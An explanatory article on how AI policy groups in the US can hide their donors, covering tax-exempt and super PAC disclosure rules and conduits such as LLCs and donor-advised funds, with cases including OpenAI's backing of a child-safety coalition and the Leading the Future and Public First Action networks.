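# Anonymous donors and conflict-of-interest disclosure in AI policy advocacy

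## AI policy groups and the rules on naming their donors

Legislators take much of their advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from outside organisations, many of which do not disclose who funds them. In a typical case, an aide to a state legislator receives a brief on an AI bill a few days before a committee vote. The brief is competent and its footnotes are accurate, and it recommends dropping the bill's requirement for outside audits of AI models. The group that sent it has a neutral name, a website and a staff list, but no list of donors. The funding may have come from an AI company, an investor in one, a foundation, or several thousand people giving $50 each. US law generally lets the group keep its donors' names private. The aide would be equally unable to identify the funders of a brief that recommended stricter audits.

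When a group has an undisclosed funder, the people it advises never learn who pays for its work. An aide has to decide how to weigh that group's advice, and the legislature has to decide what a government may require such groups to reveal.

AI super PACs, committees that spend on elections, put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. Neither figure includes gifts to nonprofits that only lobby or publish, unless the donors chose to announce them.

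### Who advises lawmakers, and how

Some advisers write under their own names. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sent California's governor a letter supporting Senate Bill 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). Trade associations speak for many companies. Think tanks and university centres publish research, usually funded by grants and gifts. Advocacy nonprofits campaign for a cause. Some coalitions exist for a single measure and may dissolve after the vote.

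These advisers often work on the same measure, sometimes on unexpected sides. KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* that lobbyists for OpenAI and for technology industry groups opposed a California bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a child advocacy nonprofit. The governor vetoed the bill in October 2025. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures, but dropped them and jointly backed a single measure.

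Experts may testify at a hearing or file written comments on an agency's draft rule, which usually leaves a public record, or brief lawmakers privately, which usually does not. A group may also give a legislator a model bill, which is draft text ready to introduce, or second a staff member to a government office while paying their salary.

Tax law does not count much of this policy advice as lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that testimony a legislature has officially requested generally does not count. Nonpartisan research may not count either, nor does contacting executive agencies about matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore give a great deal of advice in these forms without it counting toward the charity's lobbying limit.

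### What each kind of organisation must reveal

Whether a group must name its donors depends on its legal form and on whether it spends money on elections. None of the rules below requires a group to name its donors in the brief it hands the aide.

Most think tanks and private universities are **501(c)(3) charities**, and their donors can usually deduct gifts from taxable income. These charities may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work. Since "substantial" has no fixed meaning, the law offers many charities a formula instead, though few choose it. According to Chung, the formula lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, then 15%, 10% and finally 5% of further slices, up to a total of $1 million a year.

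Charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and list large donors in an attachment called Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the threshold at $5,000, but a charity with broad public support may instead use 2% of its total contributions if that is higher. The public can see the amounts but not the names, which go only to the IRS, unless the charity is a private foundation. Anyone may read the donor lists of private foundations, which are charities with few sources of money.

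Social welfare groups, which fall under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit, and the IRS accepts lobbying as their primary activity. They may also do some election work, as long as it is not their primary activity. Their Schedule B reveals less about donors than a charity's does. The IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020) relieved them of reporting donors' names even to the IRS, so they write "N/A" instead of a name. They must still keep the names in their records and produce them if the IRS asks. Trade associations, which fall under section 501(c)(6), follow the same rule.

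The annual return is also slow. In March 2026 a new 501(c)(4), Innovation Council Action, announced that it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records had found no spending. The group did not have to disclose how much it had raised until it filed its return, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 million existed. If it had bought federal campaign advertisements or given to a political committee, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, would have had a record.

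A **super PAC** is a political committee that spends independently of candidates. The FEC lets it accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions. It must register within ten days of first receiving or spending election money, according to the law firm Venable's guide *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026). It then files regular public reports, many of them monthly, that name everyone who gave more than $200.

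Super PACs mostly buy advertisements and seldom write briefs, but they matter to the aide because their backers often fund a sister nonprofit that works on policy. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation, has an offshoot called Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* identified it as a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has a linked nonprofit. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has given that nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic announced its gift, but other donors to either nonprofit do not have to announce theirs.

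Many states don't require a limited liability company (LLC) to name its owners in the papers that create it. When an LLC gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the gift. Federal rules attribute some of these gifts to the LLC's owners, depending on how the company is taxed, but in other cases the report can name only the company. California requires some LLCs that give to political committees to file a list of their members. In one such filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), OpenAI OpCo, LLC names another LLC as its member and lists Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the members of that second LLC.

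A donor-advised fund is an account inside a larger charity, called the sponsor. Under the IRS definition, the sponsor legally controls the money, but the donor can still advise where it goes. The donor takes the tax deduction in the year of the gift and can recommend grants years later. A group that receives such a grant records the sponsor's name and may never learn whose account the money came from.

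### One gift, five routes

Suppose an investor with a large holding in an AI company wants to give $1 million to support the cause in the aide's brief. The rules described above would apply to this gift.

| Route of the $1 million | Who receives the investor's name | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to a 501(c)(3) | The IRS, if the gift passes the 2% threshold | A $1 million gift with no name, in the next annual return |
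| Directly to a 501(c)(4) | Nobody outside the group, unless the IRS asks | A $1 million gift marked "N/A", in the next annual return |
| Directly to a super PAC | The FEC | The investor's name and the amount, often within weeks |
| Through an LLC to a super PAC | Possibly nobody outside the LLC | The LLC's name and the amount |
| Through a donor-advised fund to a 501(c)(3) | The fund's sponsor | A grant from the sponsor to the group, with nothing to connect it to the investor |

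A charity that uses the 2% threshold and takes in $50 million or more in a year does not have to list a $1 million donor, because $1 million is no more than 2% of the total. The biggest sponsors of donor-advised funds take in far more than $50 million, so the investor's name can be missing even from the confidential copy of the sponsor's return.

When a group discloses matters as much as what it discloses. A group whose fiscal year is the calendar year must file its 2026 return by May 2027, or by November 2027 with the usual extension. If the investor gave in January 2026, the public might wait almost two years to learn that somebody gave $1 million, by which time the bill has passed or died. Super PACs report much sooner, but their donors can still avoid being disclosed before a vote. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, described committees that formed in the last weeks before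 a primary and did not have to file until after the vote. One of them spent $6.5 million on a single Kentucky race.

The investor can also combine routes. The money might go from an LLC to a 501(c)(4), then to a super PAC. The super PAC would truthfully report the 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the public could not trace the money any further. Each organization along the way is a conduit, and the investor, whose money it was to begin with, is the original source. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* noted in 2016 that super PACs must report their donors, but not necessarily where those donors got the money. Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics, makes the same point about Leading the Future's committees and Build American AI. The practice is common well beyond AI. By Petry's figures, nonprofits and shell companies that do not disclose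 their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in the 2024 cycle.

All five routes can be lawful, and using one does not prove an intent to deceive. Many people use donor-advised funds because the tax timing suits them. A group that receives money from such a fund may be telling the truth when it says it does not know who the donor is.

### Having a stake, hiding it, and being swayed by it

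A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could sway what an adviser says, whether or not it does, so even an honest adviser can have one. A researcher who hopes for a job at an AI company has a professional stake, even if no company has paid them. A donor who owns no AI shares but expects AI to cause a catastrophe may want a particular conclusion from a think tank as much as an investor does.

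Having a stake in a policy, concealing that stake and letting it affect one's advice should be judged separately, though arguments about funding often treat them as one offence. For example, OpenAI plainly had a stake in California's Senate Bill 1119, which would regulate products like its own. But it wrote to the governor under its own name, so the governor could weigh the letter with that stake in mind.

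The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition formed to promote a measure, backed jointly by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, that would have required AI companies to check users' ages and add safeguards for minors. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, drawing on reporting by the *San Francisco Standard*, said that OpenAI was the coalition's biggest funder and perhaps its only one. Neither the coalition's website nor its emails to child safety groups mentioned OpenAI. Some groups lent their support without knowing the company was involved, and one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling".

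Even here the concealment was partial, because OpenAI's January 2026 filing with the state lists the committee's official name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the filing could have found the link, but the people who received the emails had no particular reason to look. A rule that puts a name in a government file may therefore do little to inform the person reading the brief.

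Neither episode shows that money changed anyone's advice. Showing that would require evidence of what the adviser would have said without the money, such as positions the same people took before the gift. Agreement between a funder and a group is weak evidence, because funders look for groups that already agree with them. The aide has even less evidence, since a missing donor list shows only that the group has not named its funders. The group may be protecting small donors who value their privacy. A group that publishes every name may also still write what its largest donor wants to read.

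## Finding out who pays for a group

No public record lists everyone who funds a policy group, so an aide has to combine information from several sources. It helps to start with the group's exact legal name and employer identification number, which the IRS uses to identify each organisation, because related groups often have similar names. For example, Public First PAC is separate from its linked nonprofit, Public First Action.

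### Seven places to look

The table follows the order of the search. If the vote is only days away, the aide should ask the group directly first and go through the records while waiting for a reply.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it leaves out | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own funder page | The names the group chooses to publish | Often the amounts, sometimes other funders | Up to the group |
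| Form 990 and the public copy of Schedule B | Total income and the size of large gifts | Donors' names | About five months to almost two years after the gift |
| Grant lists of foundations and other nonprofits | Grants those funders made to the group | Gifts from individuals and companies | About the same |
| FEC reports | Donors of more than $200 to federal political committees | Gifts for policy work, and donors behind a conduit | Often weeks |
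| State election and ballot-measure filings | Donors to state committees, and sometimes a committee's sponsor | Most money for research and lobbying | Days to months, depending on the state |
| Incorporation records | The date a group or company formed, and its registered agent | Donors, and in many states owners | Usually days |
| A direct question | Whatever the group will say | Anything it withholds or does not know | As soon as it answers |

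A funder page can be accurate without showing how much each funder gave. When Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute, it named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as industry-related funders, listed its philanthropic funders separately and said it would announce more later. The list is useful but gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic paid for 1% of the institute or half of it. The aide should also check the page's date and look for older copies in the Internet Archive, which may include names that the group has since removed.

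The Form 990 can show how much a group depends on its largest donors, even without their names. Suppose a think tank reports $4 million in contributions, and its Schedule B has one entry for $2.6 million. A single donor then supplied 65% of the money, and the aide can ask the think tank about that gift. The return also names directors, the best-paid contractors and related organisations, such as a lobbying arm that files its own return. The IRS and the news organisation ProPublica post returns online. Groups that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can instead file a short notice with no financial details.

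The aide can next search funders' filings, because nonprofits have to name the organisations they give to even when the recipients don't have to name their donors. Private foundations list their grants on Form 990-PF, and other nonprofits list most US grants above $5,000 on Schedule I of their Form 990. ProPublica lets anyone search the text of many returns, so the aide can enter the think tank's name and see which funders reported giving to it. Searching for its identification number and any former names is also worthwhile.

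Suppose this turns up a $2.6 million grant from one foundation and two smaller grants totaling $400,000. The large grant matches the entry in Schedule B, so the foundation is probably the unnamed donor, although two donors can give the same amount. The three grants account for $3 million, or 75% of the year's contributions. The rest may have come from individuals or companies, which don't file grant lists. A foundation whose fiscal year ends in June can also report a grant in a different year from the recipient.

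Finding a group's original donors sometimes takes more than one FEC report. American Mission, a super PAC that supports Republicans, and Think Big, one that supports Democrats, had each reported $10 million from Leading the Future by spring 2026. To learn whose money that was, the aide has to open Leading the Future's own reports. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC, lists the donors named in those reports. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each and their firm gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

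State election records work much the same way, though each state has its own rules and deadlines. The aide should search for the group's name both as a committee and as a donor. Campaign Legal Center found in Florida's database that Leading the Future was the only contributor to a state committee called American Mission Florida. Lobbying registers may also name a client, but they seldom name the people who fund that client.

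Incorporation records are more useful for finding dates and addresses than donors, and they can produce false leads. The Decoder, an AI news site, described how OpenAI looked for links between its nonprofit critics and its competitors. OpenAI suspected that one critic was connected to Elon Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's former name. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". That is a reasonable request to make of any group, including those that OpenAI funds.

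Questions put directly to a group should be specific and in writing, with a deadline for the reply. An aide might ask who supplied 5% or more of the group's income over the past two years, and who paid for the brief in question. The aide should also ask whether any AI company, or anyone with a large stake in one, contributed directly or through another organisation. A group that has promised its donors privacy can answer that with a yes or no, without naming anybody.

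### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act was public before the coalition behind the measure began recruiting. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the measure and welcomed "OpenAI's full support". CalMatters (2026) reported the agreement at the time. Neither the announcement nor the news report mentioned that a separate coalition would ask child safety groups for endorsements, or who would fund that coalition.

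OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition's committee the day before, according to a *San Francisco Standard* investigation. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), a critical article, retells this detail. The state filing fits this account. OpenAI's Statement of Members is dated 8 January 2026 near the top, and O'Leary signed it on 22 January. The committee's name on the form includes "sponsored by OpenAI" and is cut off after the next words, "and Child Safety".

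The filing identifies a sponsor but not the size of any gift. The only sum on it, $61 billion, concerns the stake that one OpenAI company holds in another. In California, a committee can count as "sponsored" if the sponsor provides at least 80% of its money, runs its administration, or sets its policy on raising and spending funds, so the label alone doesn't show that the sponsor provided most of the money. An aide who wanted the amounts would have had to look at the committee's own campaign reports.

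The people the coalition contacted saw much less. According to Zukas, emails to child safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", while OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the ballot measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with Encode AI.

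In March the coalition's consultants instead asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", and their emails left out the small-print disclosure. The law had required that disclosure in February, but it may not have applied in March because the emails no longer promoted a ballot measure. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March, and its website also left out OpenAI.

Fourteen organisations appeared on the membership page. Two left after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third group told the *Standard* that it first heard of that role when the paper's reporter called. *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* (Wilkins) reports that the groups found out only after they had signed on. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, discovered the connection beforehand and declined to join.

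The amount OpenAI gave the coalition is less clear. Gizmodo cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Act, but could not say how much had gone to the coalition. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* attributed this reply to OpenAI and coalition members: "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation."

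Common Sense Media has defended the measure in similar terms. After other advocates warned lawmakers that it would shield AI companies from liability, the organisation called it the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. These arguments for the policy do not explain why the emails and website left out the coalition's funder.

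An aide who received the coalition's principles in March, backed by fourteen organisations, could have found out most of this in an afternoon. Searching for the Act's name would have turned up the January announcement, which showed that OpenAI supported the measure. The state filing, signed almost two months before the launch, would have connected OpenAI to the coalition. Form 990 and the grant lists would not have helped, because the coalition was too new and OpenAI's operating company does not file a list of its gifts. FEC reports would not have helped either, because they cover federal elections and this was a state campaign.

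Press coverage could have misled the aide. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with a group" called the Parents and Kids Safe AI coalition, as quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A reader would naturally assume that the group already existed and had its own backers.

Phone calls might have been the quickest way to check on the coalition. Its emails named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those offices told the *Standard* that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one did not know who its members were. An aide can call the colleagues and organisations listed in a group's brief and ask what they agreed to and who they think is paying for the group.

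### Where the search runs out

The search for a group's funders usually stops at an organization that passes money on without having to name its own donors. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Public First Action, which favours stronger AI safeguards, had given $24.3 million to three super PACs. Anthropic has announced gifts of $40 million to Public First Action, but Sledge reported that Anthropic barred their use in elections. If Public First Action followed that condition, the election money came from other donors, whom the super PACs' reports do not name.

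For a grant from a donor-advised fund, tax returns show only the fund's sponsor, but the recipient may know who recommended the grant and is worth asking. Some policy projects file no tax return of their own because they operate inside a larger charity, known as a fiscal sponsor, which includes their income in its own totals.

A new group may not yet have filed a Form 990 when its advice matters most. A conservative coalition that wants tougher AI rules launched in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $10 million that year, partly on federal and state lobbying, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its first Form 990 may not be due until May 2027. An earlier example is Big Tent Project, which registered in Delaware the day after the 2020 New Hampshire Democratic primary. Campaign Legal Center (2021) found no record of a Form 990 when it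 complained to the FEC about the group.

The aide can ask for a new charity's application for tax exemption, which becomes public once the IRS approves it and usually includes a budget. Many social welfare groups never file a full application, so the remaining option is to ask them directly who funds them.

New companies can also make spending hard to trace. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were concealing which firms did their work. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 97%, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent clients outside the Leading the Future network, yet together they supposedly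 provided polling, research, text messages, television advertising and website services.

This arrangement hides who is paid. Leading the Future's donors are listed in its FEC reports, and the complaint does not allege that the companies concealed any other donors. In a separate case, Campaign Legal Center alleged that unidentified donors had used a company called ML Organization, LLC to give $500,000 to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. If that allegation is right, the company hid the source of the money, which is what an aide tracing a funder wants to know.

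Federal law requires political committees to name anyone they pay more than $200 in a year, but it does not always require them to name subcontractors. In 1983 the FEC advised Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could report its payments to a media firm without listing the firm's own payments, because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The FEC has been stricter where a vendor merely passed the money on. In a case settled in 2002, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm to keep the company's name out of his reports. The company had links to David Duke, a well-known white supremacist.

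Campaign Legal Center argues that the two Delaware companies fail the 1983 test. Its evidence is circumstantial, and it acknowledges that public records don't show whether either company has its own officers or employees. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they have complied with the law. It seems very likely that other firms did much of the work, given how many services the new companies were supposed to provide. It is less clear whether the super PACs had to name those firms. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they read the duty to report subcontractors more narrowly.

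Missing payees can still matter to an aide because two groups that appear unconnected may use the same consultants, and spending reports are one of the few places where an outsider could notice. When a group makes every payment to a single new company, its reports no longer show whether it shares consultants with another group.

### Recording the result

The aide should write down the date and results of the search, so that colleagues don't mistake an incomplete search for a group's refusal to answer.

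| Result | When to use it | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Funder known | Reliable records or the group itself identify the source of nearly all the money | "The A Foundation supplied 95% of the group's 2025 income, according to both organisations' returns." |
| Partly known | Some names are available, but a large share or an original source is missing | "Three foundations supplied 75% of the group's 2025 income. The source of the rest is unknown." |
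| Refused | The group declined to answer, or missed a deadline that the aide gave it | "The aide asked on 3 March who funds the group. It declined to say." |
| Not yet asked | The records name no funder and nobody has put the question to the group | "A search on 3 March found no named funder. Nobody has asked the group." |

If some donors' names appear in the records and the group refuses to give the others, "partly known" is the better entry, with a note of the refusal. The same applies when a group truthfully says it does not know whose donor-advised fund a grant came from.

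When the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition launched in March 2026, an entry for it could have read: "The funders are partly known. A state filing signed on 22 January names OpenAI as a sponsor. The amount and any other funders are unknown, and nobody has asked the coalition about them."

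## Judging a funder's ties to AI companies

Once the aide has a funder's name, they still have to work out how much say an AI company has in the group's work, and what that company stands to gain or lose from the bill. Industry money does not necessarily support weaker rules, because AI companies compete with each other and a rule that burdens one may help another.

### A scale of ties

The table ranks ties by how much control an AI company is likely to have over the group, starting with the most.

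| Tie | Why it ranks here | Which way the stake pulls |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company founded the group or directs it | The company can choose the message and the staff | Towards the company's own position on the bill |
| An AI company gave the group a grant | The group decides for itself but may want the grant renewed | Towards the company's position, mostly in the work that the grant pays for |
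| An executive or investor gave their own money | The donor has a large personal stake but may not speak for the company | Towards the value of everything the donor owns, which may include several AI companies |
| A foundation gave money, and its founder holds shares in an AI company | Foundation staff usually choose the grants | Towards the value of the shares, or towards the founder's convictions where the two differ |
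| Employees of AI companies gave | The employer usually has no part in the gift | Towards the employer if the staff own shares, though some staff give to their employer's opponents |

OpenAI's sponsorship of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition belongs in the top row. An example for the bottom row is a group of OpenAI employees who said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). That super PAC opposes Leading the Future, which their company's president had helped to fund.

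The ranking does not reflect the size of the gift. An investor's $50 million can matter more than a company's $50,000, so the aide should also record what share of the group's income each funder supplied.

To work out whether a funder's stake gives it a reason to support or oppose a bill, the aide can ask who would have to pay to comply and who already complies. In the case of the brief that recommended dropping outside audits, a large developer that already pays for outside testing would lose little if the law required it of everyone, and its competitors would lose more. A start-up would have an interest in dropping the audits, unless the bill exempted small companies. A company can also gain from one clause of a bill and lose from another.

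Anthropic's published policy positions show this mixture. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it favoured were for its own benefit, arguing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Several of them would indeed cost it money or restrict what it can do. By July, Anthropic (2026) wanted governments to be able to impose civil penalties and, eventually, to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. But it also wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. Those measures would protect Anthropic from foreign rivals, and the chip controls would reduce chip makers' sales. An aide reading a brief from a group that Anthropic funds should therefore judge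 the company's stake in each proposal separately.

### The two main US networks

The same questions apply to both networks.

| Question | Leading the Future and Build American AI | Public First Action and its super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI company found or direct it? | A senior OpenAI executive helped to set up Leading the Future. OpenAI denies directing it. | Two former members of Congress launched it. No company is known to direct it. |
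| Has an AI company given money? | Perplexity gave $100,000. OpenAI denies giving any. | Anthropic gave $40 million, none of it for elections. |
| Which executives and investors gave? | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $100 million, and the Brockmans gave $25 million. | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. |
| Have employees given? | No sizeable gifts from staff have come to light. | Anthropic staff have, and the group says staff at other AI companies have too. |
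| Whose names are missing? | Any donors to Build American AI other than Leading the Future | Most of the nonprofit's donors other than Anthropic |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders supplied 80% of the $125 million that Koltai found in Leading the Future's FEC filings. The firm owns part of OpenAI (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026), but it also invests in many other technology companies. Leading the Future asks for a national framework, and a single set of national rules would probably be cheaper for those companies than a different law in every state.

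The network does not oppose every rule. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the network supported New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The network also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had pushed for the stronger version as a state legislator. An aide who read only the network's endorsement of the final law would not learn how much weaker a law it had wanted.

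### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It added that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into the group's operations, and that Greg and Anna Brockman had given in a personal capacity.

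Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, collected the evidence against this account. According to the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, took part in early conversations about the need for such a group and helped set up Leading the Future. Lehane told *WIRED* that he was no longer involved in its daily operations or decisions and had given it no feedback since the launch. In June Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied that it was one.

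The head of a group ought to know who pays for it, so Leamer's message deserves some weight. But he may have been using the company's name loosely for Brockman's money, and no public record would settle this, because Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. On this evidence, the aide can record an executive's personal gift and a senior executive's help in founding the group, but a company grant remains an unproven allegation.

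The positions of OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future have also diverged. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported the company's change of course in September. A month later, Rozen's *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026) reported that the super PAC was still spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI.

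Many people in Congress seem to miss the difference. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington whom Obsolete quoted, said that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, argued that personal gifts let a company disown them or take credit for them as convenient. An aide who needs to know OpenAI's view of a bill should ask OpenAI and keep a written record of the answer.

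### Build American AI's influencer campaign

Leading the Future funds Build American AI, the nonprofit that handles its policy work. Axios reported at the launch that the nonprofit would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Some of its public messages did not carry its name.

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. She learned of the campaign when the agency invited her to join it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprinted parts of her article. The sample messages included the line "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who write about family life, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labelled their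 posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser.

Viewers therefore could not tell that Build American AI had paid for the video, and even if they had found out, they could not have seen everyone who funded Build American AI. An aide might encounter such a campaign as a wave of calls from worried constituents, with no brief or sponsor to look up.

The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its claims need checking too. It called OpenAI a funder of the network in its headline, but the passages it reprinted do not show a gift from the company. In the same *WIRED* article, OpenAI denied providing "funding or any other support" to either group.

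### Public First Action

Anthropic gave $40 million in two equal gifts, in February and July 2026, and neither can be used in elections. That ban makes the gifts less relevant to campaign finance but more relevant to a legislator's aide. The money can go only to public education and policy work, so Anthropic is paying for the sort of material that reaches the aide's office.

Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win Republicans and other conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The announcement came four days before Anthropic's second gift, but nothing public shows which donors are paying for the project.

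Most of the other donors are unknown. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million when the group announced the $80 million total in June. About three quarters of the money came from other donors. Brad Carson, who heads the group, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had contributed. If so, some of them were funding a group that opposes one backed by their own bosses or investors, but outsiders cannot check this without donors' names.

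Donors who gave directly to the linked super PACs appear in public records. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported Amodei's personal gift in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Amodei and five Anthropic employees gave more than $2.2 million in total. Anthropic's restriction does not cover these gifts because the donors used their own money.

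The news site Transformer accused Public First Action of hypocrisy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The group puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its policy priorities for AI companies, yet by the spring it had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs. Public First Action replied that its general policy is not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson said it was working for AI safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who had given $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

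Cohen is right that it is common, but that does not answer the criticism. Transformer also conceded that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. In its account, AI companies would have to disclose so that outsiders could assess dangerous products, while campaign donors disclose so that voters can see who is trying to persuade them. Public First Action can therefore consistently want AI companies to disclose without voluntarily naming its own donors, but it is in a weaker position when it complains about Leading the Future's hidden aims.

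Transformer judged Leading the Future more open than Public First Action because Leading the Future, a super PAC, names all its donors. That is true of election money, but the two networks are closer on policy work. Both networks' nonprofits withhold donors' names, and Public First Action's largest known donor announced its own gifts, including the amounts and conditions. An aide with a policy brief from either network should record the brief's funders as partly known.

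Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that promised to spend $100 million on President Trump's AI agenda, has no publicly known donors. The aide therefore cannot place it anywhere on the scale, and should not assume that an AI company funds it. Its political ties are visible. Its head, Taylor Budowich, was a White House deputy chief of staff, and Trump adviser David Sacks endorsed it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* described its plan to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda. A political committee that had listed the same website filed to close in April. When Transformer asked about that committee, a spokesperson said earlier reports about the nonprofit's spending and structure remained accurate and had never concerned the committee.

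Industry-wide totals hide these differences. The Campaign Legal Center counts OpenAI, Anthropic, and individuals such as Brockman and Andreessen among the donors behind its $180 million total, and describes the money as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. That description does not fit Anthropic's $40 million, if the total includes it. The total also combines money from donors who fund opposing sides of the same debate, so although it gives a fair idea of how much money is involved, it can't be used to predict which side a particular brief will favor.

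### Groups with funders close to Anthropic

Critics of the AI safety movement say that Anthropic's influence extends well beyond its own gifts. Crozier (2026) made this claim about organisations that warn of harm from AI in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the *Washington Examiner*. Some financial links are real. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Opposing super PACs accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, declined to comment.

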